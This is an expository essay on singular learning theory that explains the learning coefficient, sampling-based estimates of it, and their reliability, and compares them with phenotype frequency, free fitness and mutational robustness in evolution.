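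The requirement of identical predictions also matters when comparing regions. Suppose two solutions have the same true average loss but make different predictions on the training distribution. Their total losses on *n* examples typically differ by an amount proportional to √n, which eventually exceeds any multiple of log *n*. The advantage of a lower λ is therefore clearest when two solutions agree on the training distribution and differ only elsewhere. The two goals in the video game, "go to the coin" and "move right", are such a pair.

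### When counting directions works

In the seven-parameter tanh network from the first section, b₂ and c₂ are free at a typical setting with a₂ = 0, and the loss rises quadratically as the other five parameters move away from their correct values. Here λ is half the number of these constrained directions, or 5/2. An isolated setting that needs both hidden units has seven constrained directions, so λ = 7/2. Where the plane a₂ = 0 meets the plane b₂ = 0, λ is still 5/2, but the loss contains a term like a²b², so the multiplicity rises to 2.

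Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, proves a version of this rule for networks whose units raise their inputs to a fixed power. The result depends on the number of independent directions in which a small step from a given setting changes the function to first order. If this number is at its maximum at every setting that computes the function, λ is exactly half of it and the multiplicity is 1.

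The rule fails when the loss rises more slowly than a quadratic. For the loss w⁴, λ is 1/4. The rule gives 1/2, because the minimum is a single point and so the only direction is constrained. Counting by curvature gives 0, because the second derivative at the minimum is zero and so the direction looks free.

One of Graziani's examples shows that this can happen in a neural network. A network with one input *x*, input weight *a*, output weight *b*, and one hidden unit that raises its input to the power *r* computes b aʳ xʳ. This is the zero function whenever a = 0 or b = 0. Away from the point where these two lines cross, each has one free direction and one constrained direction. But the loss grows like b² near the line b = 0, which gives λ = 1/2, and like a^(2r) near the line a = 0, which gives λ = 1/(2r). For r = 3, the two values differ by 1/3, so at n = 10,000 the posterior odds are about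 20 to 1 in favor of settings near a = 0, up to a constant factor.

In general, half the number of constrained directions is therefore only an upper limit on λ. Graziani also proves a tighter limit of (d + r)/4, where *d* is the number of directions that don't come from the network's symmetries and *r* is the number of those that change the function to first order. (This *r* is unrelated to the power in the previous example.) The same bound applies to w⁴ and a²b², where r = 0 and λ equals the bound.

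It would also be a mistake to read a low λ as a sign that a function is simple in itself. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one parameter between 0 and 1,

f(x, w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x)

where f₁ has a short description, such as the identity function, and f₂ is a random lookup table. At w = 1 the model computes f₁ with λ = 1/2, and at w = 0 it computes f₂ with λ = 1/16. The lookup table has the lower λ only because of how the parameter enters the model. Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived, and suggest that parameters in real networks may behave more like source code, but they leave open whether λ tracks any more general kind of simplicity there.

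### Estimating λ in a trained network

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for most networks, so researchers estimate it by sampling. Watanabe developed the method in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012), and Lau and colleagues adapted it to the neighborhood of a single trained solution.

The method relies on a simple relation. If we draw parameters near w* with probability proportional to exp(−tK), then for large *t* the average of K is about λ/t. With t = 1,000, the average rise in loss is 1/2,000 for w² and 1/4,000 for w⁴. The samples for w⁴ stray several times farther from zero, but their loss rises only half as much. Multiplying the average rise by *t* recovers λ:

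estimate of λ = t × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

Lau and colleagues set *t* = *n*/log *n*. Watanabe showed that with this choice, the average total loss of the samples matches the free energy up to and including the λ log *n* term, so the method can be used without knowing the true data distribution. For a million examples, *t* is about 72,000, and an average rise in loss of 0.001 gives an estimated learning coefficient of 72.

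To draw the samples, Lau and colleagues start at the trained parameters w* and take many small steps. Each step combines a move down the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data, a pull back toward w* with strength γ, and a move in a random direction. This procedure is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It resembles SGD, but they use it to measure the surroundings of a solution that training has already found.

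Lau and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the pull toward w* leaves λ unchanged if γ is suitable. A multiplicity above 1 biases the estimate at realistic values of *t*, as Cai (2026) notes in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*. For a²b² on the square used above, where λ is 0.5, exact sampling would give about 0.41 at t = 10,000 and only 0.45 at t = 100 million.

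### How reliable the estimates are

The main test uses deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices with no nonlinear step between them. They can compute only linear functions, but many combinations of matrices have the same product, so their solutions are degenerate. Mathematicians have worked out λ exactly for these networks. Lau and colleagues' estimates agreed closely with the theoretical values in networks of up to 100 million parameters, including at solutions SGD found.

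Furman and Lau also compared SGLD with an older sampler that computes gradients on the full data set. They used a small ReLU network and between 100 and 100,000 examples. The two samplers gave almost identical estimates, so SGLD's small batches did little harm in that setting.

These deep linear tests compared the estimate at a randomly chosen solution with the smallest λ among all solutions, which may be lower than the true λ at that point. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) avoided this mismatch by building a benchmark of solutions with known λ. It includes the most degenerate solutions, in networks of up to 100 million parameters, and typically less degenerate ones, in networks of about 10,000 parameters or fewer. They tested five samplers on it at a range of step sizes.

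Every sampler's average error was near zero at some step size, but for plain SGLD, many runs broke down numerically at those step sizes. RMSProp-SGLD and an Adam-like variant, which both adapt the step size separately for each parameter, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less between runs. In the larger networks, they were also better at ranking solutions by λ, and this ranking is often what matters in practice.

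The errors depended on how degenerate the solution was. In the smaller networks, plain SGLD was accurate at the less degenerate solutions but underestimated λ at the most degenerate ones. The two adaptive samplers overestimated λ at the less degenerate solutions, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. Both patterns would tend to exaggerate the difference in λ between a more and a less degenerate solution. The estimates are therefore safer for ranking solutions than for calculating posterior odds, which depend on the size of that difference.

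Existing proofs that SGLD samples correctly require that the gradient not grow too quickly far from the solution. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that deep linear networks with two or more layers violate this assumption, so no theory yet explains the good results. Deep linear networks are also an easy case in one respect, because their λ always equals half the number of constrained directions. The benchmark therefore does not test minima like w⁴, where that rule fails.

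Most other networks have no known λ to check against, so when Hitchcock and Hoogland tested the samplers on a small language model, they judged them by stability instead. When the step size was too large, RMSProp-SGLD failed obviously, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate numbers. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) rejects sampler settings if the loss spikes, fails to level off, or levels off at different values in independent runs. The paper leaves the robustness of this procedure to future work.

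The estimate also depends on γ. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, the estimate for a single trained model changed steadily with the logarithm of γ. Estimates are therefore comparable only if they use the same sampler settings, and their absolute values should be interpreted with caution.

Measurements taken partway through training can also be inaccurate because the parameters may not yet be at a minimum. If the loss still slopes downward, the samples can have a lower average loss than the starting point, which can make the estimate negative. Cai uses the variance of the loss instead of its average, which removes the need for a baseline. But a slope then raises the estimate instead of lowering it, and noise from small batches also adds to the variance. In one set of image classifiers, Cai attributed 77.5% of the uncorrected variance at the 40th pass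 through the data to that noise.

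## Is the learning coefficient the counterpart of neutral set size?

The learning coefficient λ corresponds to the number of constraints a solution has to satisfy. In evolution, that number is proportional to minus the logarithm of phenotype frequency. λ is therefore not a direct counterpart of neutral set size, since a larger neutral set favors a phenotype, while a larger λ counts against a solution.

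### Counting constraints

Martin and colleagues describe the effect of a biomorph's unused genes with a simple model. Each position in a genotype is either constrained, so that any change there alters the phenotype, or unconstrained, so that any value will do. If *c* of the *L* positions are constrained and each position can hold *k* letters, then k^(L−c) of the k^L genotypes produce the phenotype, and its frequency is

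f = k^(−c)

With four letters and ten constrained sites, *f* is 4⁻¹⁰, or about one in a million. Sequence length doesn't affect *f*, but it changes the size of the neutral set, which has about a million members at length 20 and a trillion at length 30. Constraining an eleventh site would divide both *f* and the size of the set by four.

For a network whose loss rises quadratically in *r* directions and stays flat in the others, λ is r/2, as the previous section explained. Each constraint multiplies the volume within a loss tolerance ε by something proportional to √ε:

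V(ε) ∝ (√ε)^r = ε^(r/2)

A constrained direction thus acts like a constrained site with an alphabet of 1/√ε letters. At ε = 1/16 the alphabet has four letters, and ten constrained directions (λ = 5) contribute a factor of 4⁻¹⁰, just as ten constrained sites do. In logarithms, the two formulas are

−log f = c log k

−log V(ε) = λ log(1/ε) + a constant

So 2λ corresponds to *c*, and λ log(1/ε) corresponds to −log *f*. This correspondence is an inference from the two formulas, not a published theorem.

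The nearest published result comes from Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, who work with minimum description length. This approach judges a model by the number of bits needed to transmit first the model and then the data encoded with its help. They give each candidate model a code of length

log(total parameter volume / volume within ε of the candidate)

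and prove that this length grows as λ log(1/ε), minus (m − 1) log log(1/ε), where *m* is the multiplicity, plus a bounded term. The volume share inside the logarithm has the role of phenotype frequency. They also show that the best tolerance for *n* examples is of order 1/n. A finer one spends bits on distinctions that the data can't support, and a coarser one makes the data expensive to encode. With *n* examples, then, the alphabet has roughly √n letters.

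Urdshals and colleagues tested the link between λ and information on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. One of their compression methods was quantization, which rounds each parameter to one of a limited set of values, so that these values form a literal alphabet. Models with a higher estimated λ tolerated less compression. For quantization, the relation between λ and compressibility in bits was linear over a large part of training. This suggests that the estimates rank models sensibly, but a correlation can't confirm their absolute values.

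The number of constraints can be fractional in both fields. In RNA, a base pair allows six of the sixteen combinations of two letters, so it counts as log₄(16/6), or about 0.7 of a constraint. If −log₄ *f* is taken as the effective count, the most common folded structure of length 12 has 3.1 constraints and the rarest has 9.1. Similarly, the loss w⁴ has λ = 1/4, which counts as half a constraint.

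The model also relates λ to mutational robustness, ρ. A mutation is neutral exactly when it hits an unconstrained site, so ρ = 1 − c/L. Each unconstrained site adds 1/L to robustness but multiplies the size of the neutral set by *k*, so robustness rises with the logarithm of frequency. Robustness also resembles λ in that it describes the surroundings of one solution rather than a total over the whole space.

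### Where the match breaks

λ is only an exponent, and the constant in front of it can matter more. Suppose region A has λ = 1 and constant 10⁻⁶, while region B has λ = 2 and constant 1. Their near-optimal volumes are 10⁻⁶ε and ε². By the formula for posterior mass in the previous section, if both regions fit equally well and have multiplicity 1, their masses are about

A: 10⁻⁶ / n

B: 2 / n²

A has more mass than B only when *n* exceeds 2 million. B has 200 times the mass of A with 10,000 examples, although B's λ is twice as high, but A has 100 times the mass of B with 200 million examples.

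A constant as small as 10⁻⁶ can easily arise, either from steep walls in the constrained directions or from free directions that are not entirely free. If 20 free parameters can each vary over only half of their range, the volume falls by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million, while λ stays the same. With 1,000 such parameters, the factor is about 10³⁰¹. Even with a trillion examples, λ would have to differ by about 25 to offset that. The constrained-sites model has no such factor, because its free sites can take any letter.

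In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician, gives a similar warning about the theory's prediction that the posterior jumps between kinds of solution as data accumulate. Since nobody knows the lower-order terms, he thinks it is reasonable to doubt that the jumps happen in real systems until experiments show them.

Another difference is that λ is local, whereas a neutral set includes every genotype with the phenotype, wherever it lies. In a network with 100 hidden tanh units, a function that needs all of them has 2¹⁰⁰ × 100!, or about 10¹⁸⁸, equivalent solutions, related by swapping units and flipping signs. All have the same λ. Including them all multiplies the function's volume by that number, which at *n* = 10,000 has the same effect as lowering λ by 47. The factor cancels if the competing function has as many copies. Murfet told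 AXRP that symmetries present throughout parameter space are "boring" for this reason, and that the interesting degeneracy differs between solutions.

Neutral sets contain symmetric copies too. In the biomorph model, even a drawing with no free genes has two genotypes, because the drawing is symmetric and reversing the signs of the three genes that set horizontal positions leaves it unchanged. When a neutral set is split into several networks, as in RNA, a population may explore only one of them. λ is therefore closer to a property of one neutral network than of the whole set. If several regions compute the same function, their volumes add, but the region with the lowest λ dominates the sum as ε shrinks. So the learning coefficient of a whole model is the minimum over its solutions, whereas the size of a neutral set is the total number of genotypes across all its networks.

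The word "neutral" also means something different for networks. A neutral set contains only genotypes with exactly the right phenotype, but a network's exact solutions usually have zero volume, so all the posterior weight comes from parameter settings that are nearly right. The older definition from population genetics fits networks better. *Towards a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning* (2021) uses a version of it, in which a change is neutral if its effect on fitness is below the noise level. That level falls as the population grows, much as the tolerance of 1/n falls with more data.

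Phenotype frequency, by contrast, is fixed. With a four-letter alphabet, a phenotype with ten constraints is always 16 times as frequent as one with twelve. For parameters, going from ten constraints to twelve raises λ by 1, which divides the posterior mass by about *n*, up to a constant factor. Ignoring that constant, the mass is divided by 100 with 100 examples and by a million with a million. More data can therefore reverse which of two equally good solutions has more posterior mass, as in the crossover above.

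Finally, the usual definition of phenotype frequency, *f*, counts every genotype equally, though biologists could weight genotypes unequally, for example to allow for mutation bias. Functional volume and posterior mass weight each parameter setting by the prior. All smooth priors that are positive around a solution give the same λ there, but they can give different masses. Under a standard Gaussian prior, moving 1,000 weights from one standard deviation from zero to two lowers the prior density by a factor of about 10⁶⁵¹.

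### Functional volume, local volume and λ

Two other quantities, the functional volume P(f) from the first section and local volume, avoid some of these problems. Local volume is the amount of parameter space around one trained network where the network's behavior stays almost the same. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, count a parameter setting if the behavior stays within a fixed tolerance along the whole straight line from the trained parameters to that setting. They weight the resulting region by the distribution from which training draws its starting point.

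| Measure | Closest counterpart in evolution | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional volume, P(f) | Phenotype frequency | Predicting which function random sampling would find | Combines all the ways of computing a function |
| Local volume at a fixed tolerance | Share of genotypes in one neutral network | Comparing particular trained networks | Depends on the tolerance and the prior |
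| λ | Number of constraints | Comparing equally good solutions as data grow | Leaves out the constant |

Functional volume is the most direct counterpart of phenotype frequency, because it covers every region and includes the constants and the prior. But using it requires a rule for when two networks count as computing the same function.

Local volume includes the constant but covers only the region near one solution. Scherlis and Belrose use the volume itself because they compare networks from unrelated parts of parameter space, at tolerances that are not close to zero. They usually measure the change in the network's outputs instead of the loss, so the network does not have to be at a minimum of the loss. Weighting by the starting distribution also keeps the volume finite. In one of their data sets, images of handwritten digits, some pixels were never used, so the weights attached to them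 had no effect. Those weights are the counterpart of unconstrained sites, but they can change without limit, which makes the region's unweighted volume infinite.

One of their results shows that an exponent can reveal little at a practical tolerance. When they varied the tolerance ε for a small language model, local volume changed roughly as ε^(d/2), where *d* is the number of parameters. An ordinary bowl with no degeneracy would scale the same way, but published estimates of λ are lower than d/2. An image classifier gave a similar result over a range of tolerances. If two networks of the same size both follow this rule, any difference in their volumes must come from the constant factor.

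Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the exponent is so high because they measured changes in output, or because their Gaussian prior limits the flat directions. The method could also contribute, because it measures how far the network can move along random lines, and almost every line in a high-dimensional space runs partly in a steep direction. The distance along such a line scales as √ε even if other directions are much flatter, so a modest number of samples could give d/2 whatever the true exponent is.

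λ answers a narrower question, namely which of two equally good solutions the posterior will favor once there are enough data.

### Does plain counting already give the result?

If a low λ just means that a solution takes up a lot of parameter space, one could ask why the theory is needed. A computer stores each parameter with a limited number of bits, so a network has a finite number of possible settings. In principle, one could count the fraction of settings that compute each function. Minus the logarithm of that fraction would measure the function's complexity, and simple functions would tend to be common because they leave many bits free to vary. The fraction is the function's phenotype frequency, and it requires no algebraic geometry. Networks also keep working when engineers store their parameters with fewer bits, which suggests that generalization does not depend on infinitely precise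 parameters.

One reply is that counting the settings that compute each function does not distinguish among those settings. Suppose a network computes θ₁θ₂x and the correct function is zero. Every setting with θ₁ = 0 or θ₂ = 0 is then a perfect solution. The count for the zero function is the same at (0, 0) and (0, 1), but in singular learning theory the posterior puts more probability near (0, 0), where the two lines of solutions cross, than near (0, 1).

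Counting can reproduce this if it also treats nearly identical functions as the same. Suppose the parameters lie on a grid with spacing 0.001, and a slope θ₁θ₂ counts as zero if its absolute value is at most 0.0001. Then all 441 grid points within 0.01 of the origin in each coordinate qualify, but in a square of the same size around (0, 1), only the 21 points with θ₁ = 0 qualify. So the objection still holds despite this reply, although the counts now depend on the grid spacing and the cutoff for the slope.

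The example also shows that the preference for the crossing point can be weak. As in the a²b² example, λ is the same all along the two lines, and only the multiplicity is higher where they cross. When both parameters range from −1 to 1, the square within 0.1 of the origin makes up 1% of the space. On a very fine grid, it contains 55% of the qualifying settings when the limit on the slope is 10⁻⁴, and still only 76% when the limit is 10⁻⁸.

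Which setting training finds can matter even if all of them compute the same function, because training usually stops slightly short of a perfect solution. An error of 0.01 in θ₁ gives a slope of 0.01 at θ₂ = 1, but only 0.0001 at θ₂ = 0.01. The setting matters more when two solutions agree on the training data but behave differently elsewhere. Those solutions are different functions, though, so counting can compare them as well.

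λ also describes how these counts change with resolution, which a count on one grid can't show. We can therefore use it to predict how the balance between solutions changes as *n* grows. Finite precision limits how far this prediction holds. If each parameter has 1,000 possible values and the loss has ordinary curvature, the alphabet stops growing at about √n = 1,000, or a million examples. Beyond that, each constraint reduces the count by a fixed factor, as in a genome.

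λ is also more practical to work with, because one can estimate it by sampling around a single solution. Nobody can count all the settings of a large network, and the count would depend on the network's number format. Defining λ as a volume exponent takes no advanced mathematics, and algebraic geometry is needed only to calculate it exactly.

The objection is therefore right that counting can explain why simple functions are common. It is less convincing if it means that λ adds nothing, because a single count does not show how the posterior changes with data.

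### Errors in a program's code

In the constrained-sites model, a site is free if mutations there do no harm. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2026) connects λ to errors in a similar way, but for programs instead of neural networks. The programs are Turing machines, simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape. Each program has a table of instructions that specifies which symbol to write, which internal state to enter and which way to move. Another machine, called a universal Turing machine, runs the program by reading this table.

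Murfet and Troiani get a continuous parameter space by making every entry in the table uncertain. Each time the universal machine reads an entry, it gets a wrong value with some probability. These error probabilities are the parameters, and the ordinary program is the point where they are all zero. An error syndrome is a record of which readings went wrong and how.

For a program that is correct on every input, let wᵢ be the probability of error type *i*, and let gᵢ(x) be the number of ways in which a single error of that type makes the output wrong on input *x*. When errors are rare,

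P(wrong output on x) ≈ g₁(x)w₁ + g₂(x)w₂ + …

Near the program, the excess loss K is within constant factors of the average of this probability squared. If a single error of some type never changes the output, the loss is flat to second order in the direction of that error type. If two types of error cause failures on the same inputs in the same proportions, the loss curves in only one independent direction for the two types together.

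Murfet and Troiani work this out for a program that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. Its table has six instructions and 30 possible errors. They run it for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters. For 24 of the errors, a single occurrence never affects the output. Of the other six, three cause failures only on the string BA, so they share one pattern of failures. The six errors therefore produce four independent patterns, and the loss has curvature in only four of the 30 directions.

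The learning coefficient λ is not necessarily 4/2. Two of the flat directions lead outside the space of noisy programs, because they trade one error against another and would require a negative probability. Inside that space, each of the six harmful errors raises the loss by itself, and a low loss requires all six probabilities to be small. The 24 errors that are harmless individually can also do damage in combination. For example, one pair makes the program give the wrong answer on the string A.

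Tolerating errors lowers an upper bound on λ. Suppose we allow only *D* types of error, and the program still gives the right output after any *j* of them. At least *j* + 1 errors must then occur together to cause a failure. If all the error probabilities are about *w*, the probability of failure is at most of order w^(j+1), and the loss is at most of order w^(2(j+1)). Murfet and Troiani prove that, for the model restricted to these errors,

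λ ≤ D / (2(j + 1))

With no error tolerance, the bound is the usual D/2. For the 24 errors that are harmless one at a time, it is 24/4 = 6 instead of 12. The bound does not extend to the full set of errors, because a mistake in the last step can change the output with no time left to correct it.

A harmless error closely resembles a neutral mutation, and a program that tolerates errors resembles a robust genotype. But a mutation changes the code for the whole run, whereas each of these errors affects only one reading, so the same entry can be read correctly at one step and incorrectly at the next. The geometry also depends on the universal machine. If the machine had a built-in shortcut that skipped part of a program, errors in that part would no longer matter. Neutral sets likewise depend on how an organism's development turns genes into traits.

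Unlike phenotype frequency, λ can distinguish between two programs that give the same outputs. If one tolerates errors better and has a lower λ, the posterior will eventually favor it. Functional volume counts the two programs together. Murfet and Troiani have not yet shown such a difference in their main example, where they compared two programs for finding an A on one type of error and the learning coefficient for that error was 1/2 in both. They also expect lower-order terms to matter when comparing programs, and describe λ as a starting point for the theory.

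## What does each search settle on if it runs for a long time?

A population usually finds a frequent phenotype first, but it may not stay there. Mutation keeps producing new phenotypes, eventually including rare ones, and a fitter one can take over. *From genotypes to organisms* (2020), a review of genotype-phenotype maps, therefore classes the arrival of the frequent as an effect outside the steady state. The Bayesian posterior does not depend on timing, so its closest counterpart in evolution is the share of time a population spends in each phenotype over the very long run.

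### Free fitness

This share is easiest to calculate when mutations are so rare that all members of the population have the same genotype. Evolution is then a series of replacements, in which one genotype after another takes over the population.

Take two neighboring genotypes in a Wright–Fisher population of 1,000, one of them 0.1% fitter than the other. A single mutant of the fitter type has about a 0.23% chance of taking over a population of the other type. A mutant in the opposite direction has a 0.031% chance, so the uphill replacement is 7.4 times as likely. If mutation is equally common in both directions, the two kinds of replacement balance only when the population spends 7.4 times as long at the fitter genotype. The same reasoning for every pair of neighbors gives

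share of time at a genotype ∝ exp(ν × log fitness)

where ν is about 2*N* in this model. Here ν is 2,000 and the difference in log fitness is 0.001, so the ratio is e², or 7.4. Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, used a precise analogy with thermodynamics to derive such steady states. Log fitness corresponds to minus the energy, and ν to the inverse of the temperature.

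All genotypes with the same phenotype have the same fitness here, so adding up their shares gives

share of time in a phenotype ∝ *f* × exp(ν × log fitness)

Taking the logarithm and dividing by ν gives the phenotype's free fitness:

free fitness = log fitness + (log *f*) / ν

Biologists usually write this with the number of genotypes in place of *f*, which adds the same constant for every phenotype. The idea comes from the biologist Yoh Iwasa. His summary of his own work, *進化で常に増大する自由適応度* ("free fitness that always increases in evolution"; 巌佐, 1991), defines free fitness as log fitness plus entropy. He reports that in many models of evolution, free fitness rises steadily and reaches its maximum at equilibrium.

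Suppose one phenotype is 10,000 times as frequent as another. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.21, so with *N* = 1,000 the rarer phenotype makes up for its rarity if its log fitness is higher by 9.21/2,000, or about 0.0046, which is a fitness advantage of less than half a percent. The table compares first arrival with long-run occupancy when the rarer phenotype's log fitness is higher by 0.01.

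| Population | Chance that the rarer phenotype appears first | Log-fitness advantage that cancels its rarity | Long-run odds, rarer to more frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,001 | 0.046 | 1 to 1,350 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,001 | 0.0046 | 48,500 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,001 | 0.00046 | 7 × 10⁸² to 1 |

Population size doesn't affect the odds of which phenotype arrives first, but it strongly affects the long-run odds. A population of 1,000 will almost certainly find the frequent phenotype first, yet eventually spend nearly all its time in the rarer one. Fitness also matters more in the long run. Doubling a phenotype's fitness advantage doubles its odds of fixing first, but its long-run odds grow exponentially with that advantage.

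The value of ν depends on how the population reproduces. For diploids, which carry two copies of each gene, it is about 4*N*. *Graph-structured populations elucidate the role of deleterious mutations in long-term evolution* (2025) gives *N* − 1 and *N* − 2 for two versions of the Moran model, in which individuals reproduce one at a time. If ν were near 1,000 instead of 2,000, the break-even advantage in the example would be 0.0092.

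Khatri and Goldstein (2015), in *A coarse-grained biophysical model of sequence evolution*, applied free fitness to a protein that controls a gene by binding to DNA. They represented the protein and its binding site as strings of zeros and ones, where each mismatch weakens binding. With 20 positions, there is one way to have no mismatches and 4,845 ways to have four. Suppose each phenotype's log fitness is below that of a perfect match by 0.0005 times the square of the number of mismatches. By their formula, a diploid population of 100 most often has four mismatches and spends 0.16% of its time with a perfect match. The most common number of mismatches is one in a population of 1,000 and zero in a population of 10,000.

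Small populations therefore tend to be closer to the point where binding fails. Khatri and Goldstein use this to explain why small populations might split into separate species faster. After two lineages separate, a protein from one is more likely to fail to bind the other's DNA. *From genotypes to organisms* gives a similar explanation for why natural proteins are only slightly more stable than they need to be. Far more sequences give poor stability than high stability, and selection cannot entirely overcome that imbalance.

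These results assume a fixed environment and enough time for the population to move back and forth between phenotypes. That can take an extremely long time. In the earlier example of a monomorphic population, the median wait for a phenotype with a frequency of 10⁻⁸ was 12 trillion generations.

### The same trade-off in the posterior

The posterior mass of a region has the same form as the long-run share of a phenotype. With a multiplicity of 1 and *c* for the constant factors, the two are

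share of time in a phenotype ∝ *f* × exp(ν × log fitness)

posterior mass of a region ∝ *c* n^(−λ) × exp(−n × loss)

Log fitness corresponds to minus the loss, ν to the number of training examples *n*, and phenotype frequency to *c* n^(−λ). Minus the logarithm of the posterior mass is the free energy from the section on the learning coefficient, and dividing it by −*n* gives the counterpart of free fitness. Suppose there are 2,000 examples and one region has 10,000 times as much near-optimal volume as another. The larger region has less posterior mass if its loss is higher by more than 0.0046 per example. The margin is the same for a population of 1,000 because *n* and ν are equal.

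Doubling a population halves the margin, since *f* stays the same. Doubling the data reduces the margin by slightly less than half, because n^(−λ) also changes. If the constants are equal, a difference of 1.21 in λ gives a volume ratio of about 10,000 at *n* = 2,000 and 23,000 at *n* = 4,000. The margin therefore falls from 0.0046 to 0.0025, rather than to the 0.0023 that halving would give.

As the population or the amount of data grows, a region's size matters less compared with its fitness or loss. *Graph-structured populations* shows that in the Moran model, an infinitely large population only moves to higher fitness. Similarly, the posterior concentrates on the lowest loss when data are unlimited.

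### Survival of the flattest

When mutations are common, a population contains many related genotypes at once, and the form of free fitness given above no longer applies. Each genotype loses some of its offspring to harmful mutations, so its success depends on its mutational robustness as well as how fast it reproduces.

Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, illustrate this with two strains. Strain A reproduces 10% faster than strain B, but 40% of mutations kill A's offspring and only 20% kill B's. If offspring carry *U* new mutations on average, the relative growth rates are

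A: 1.1 × exp(−0.4*U*)

B: exp(−0.2*U*)

Genotype A wins at low mutation rates, but genotype B wins once the mutation rate *U* exceeds 0.48. At *U* = 1, A's growth rate is 0.74 and B's is 0.82. This effect is called survival of the flattest because fitness falls off less steeply around B than around A.

*Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) reports an experiment with self-copying computer programs. Each of 40 ancestors evolved in two environments that differed only in mutation rate, which was four times as high in one as in the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the program from the low-mutation environment evolved to copy itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. When the two programs in each of these 12 pairs competed directly, the faster one always won at low mutation rates and the slower one always won at high rates. Wilke and Adami add that in two pairs,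 the program that lost at high rates copied itself more than ten times as fast as the winner.

A slow but robust mutant can also invade an established fast strain. Wilke and Adami report that its chance of taking over is above zero exactly when its descendants as a group would grow faster than the current population. The mutant's own speed has little effect on that chance. But they considered the evidence from real viruses weak. In one experiment with an animal virus, a strain took over when it started as a tenth of the population but not as a thousandth. Chance or other forms of selection could also explain that result.

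In *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection*, Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011) argue that survival of the flattest is ordinary natural selection acting on a genotype's copying speed multiplied by its robustness. In one of their models, the best sequence has 20 letters and copies itself five times as fast as any other. If each letter has more than about a 7.7% chance of being miscopied, fewer than a fifth of its copies are correct, and the best sequence disappears because the others grow faster as a group.

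Survival of the flattest depends on neutral set size only through robustness. The constrained-sites model from the previous section lets us compare this effect with free fitness. If a phenotype has *c* constrained sites, each mutating with probability μ, and any change there is lethal, a fraction of about exp(−μ*c*) of its offspring survive. Each constraint therefore lowers the logarithm of the growth rate by μ. In a monomorphic population, each constraint divides *f* by the alphabet size *k*, which lowers free fitness by (log *k*)/ν. For the posterior, each constraint adds 1/2 to λ, which has the same effect as raising the loss per example by (log *n*)/(2*n*), ignoring the constant.

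| Long-run outcome | Cost of one constraint | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monomorphic population | (log k)/ν | 0.00069 for four letters and N = 1,000 |
| Large, diverse population | μ | 0.00001 for μ = 10⁻⁵ |
| Bayesian posterior | (log n)/(2n) | 0.00046 for n = 10,000 |

This comparison follows from the simplified model and is not a published result. With a four-letter alphabet, a 10,000-fold difference in frequency corresponds to 6.6 constraints. That is equivalent to a log-fitness difference of 0.0046 in the monomorphic population, as before, but 0.000066 in the diverse one. The first figure would fall with a larger population, and the second would rise with a higher mutation rate. The posterior is more like the monomorphic case, because the penalty for each constraint falls as *n* grows and does not depend on any mutation rate.

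### Where a population gathers within a neutral set

Selection for robustness also affects where a population goes within a single neutral network, even though all its genotypes have the same fitness. *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen, 1999) works this out for a population whose mutants have much lower fitness if they leave the network. The paper measures a genotype's robustness by its neutrality, the number of its neutral neighbors.

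The smallest useful example is a path of three genotypes, A–B–C. A and C each have one neutral neighbor and B has two, so the unweighted average is 1.33 neutral neighbors. Mutants of B are more likely to survive, and B receives neutral mutants from both sides, while A and C receive them only from B. A large, diverse population settles at 29% A, 41% B and 29% C. Weighted by these shares, the average rises to 1.41.

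These shares stay in the same proportions when each genotype's share is replaced with the sum of its neighbors' shares. A goes from 0.293 to 0.414 and B from 0.414 to 0.586, so both grow by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. This factor is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for each pair of neighbors and a 0 for every other pair. Van Nimwegen and colleagues proved that the average neutrality of a very large population always equals this eigenvalue. It therefore depends only on the shape of the network, not on the mutation rate or on how unfit the other genotypes are.

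The effect disappears in a monomorphic population, which moves like what they call a "blind ant". The ant picks at random from all possible mutations and stays where it is if the chosen one would take it off the network. It leaves A and C less often than it leaves B, but it also arrives at them less often, so in the long run it spends a third of its time at each of the three genotypes. Its average neutrality is therefore 1.33, the unweighted average over the network. A "myopic ant" that picks only among neutral neighbors would spend half its time at B, for an average of 1.5. The preference for well-connected genotypes therefore depends on what happens after a harmful mutation. The blind ant stays put and tries again, whereas in a diverse population the mutant's line dies out and descendants of other individuals replace it.

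Van Nimwegen and colleagues tested the theory on simulated RNA of length 18, using a neutral network of 51,028 sequences. Its sequences have 12.0 neutral neighbors on average, out of 54 possible. The network's largest eigenvalue is about 15.7, and the average number of neutral neighbors in large populations converged to that value from both robust and fragile starting sequences. Smaller populations averaged between 12.0 and 15.7. The full effect appeared only when the population produced about 500 mutants per generation.

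In *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations*, Bloom, Lu and colleagues (2007) tested the prediction on a real enzyme. In each generation they introduced random mutations into its gene and kept only the versions with at least 75% of the original activity. They evolved a diverse population for 15 generations, testing 435 mutants in each and letting all the working ones contribute to the next. They also ran 22 lineages, each with a single sequence, for 25 generations, testing one mutant per generation. If that mutant failed, the lineage kept its old sequence, just as the blind ant stays put.

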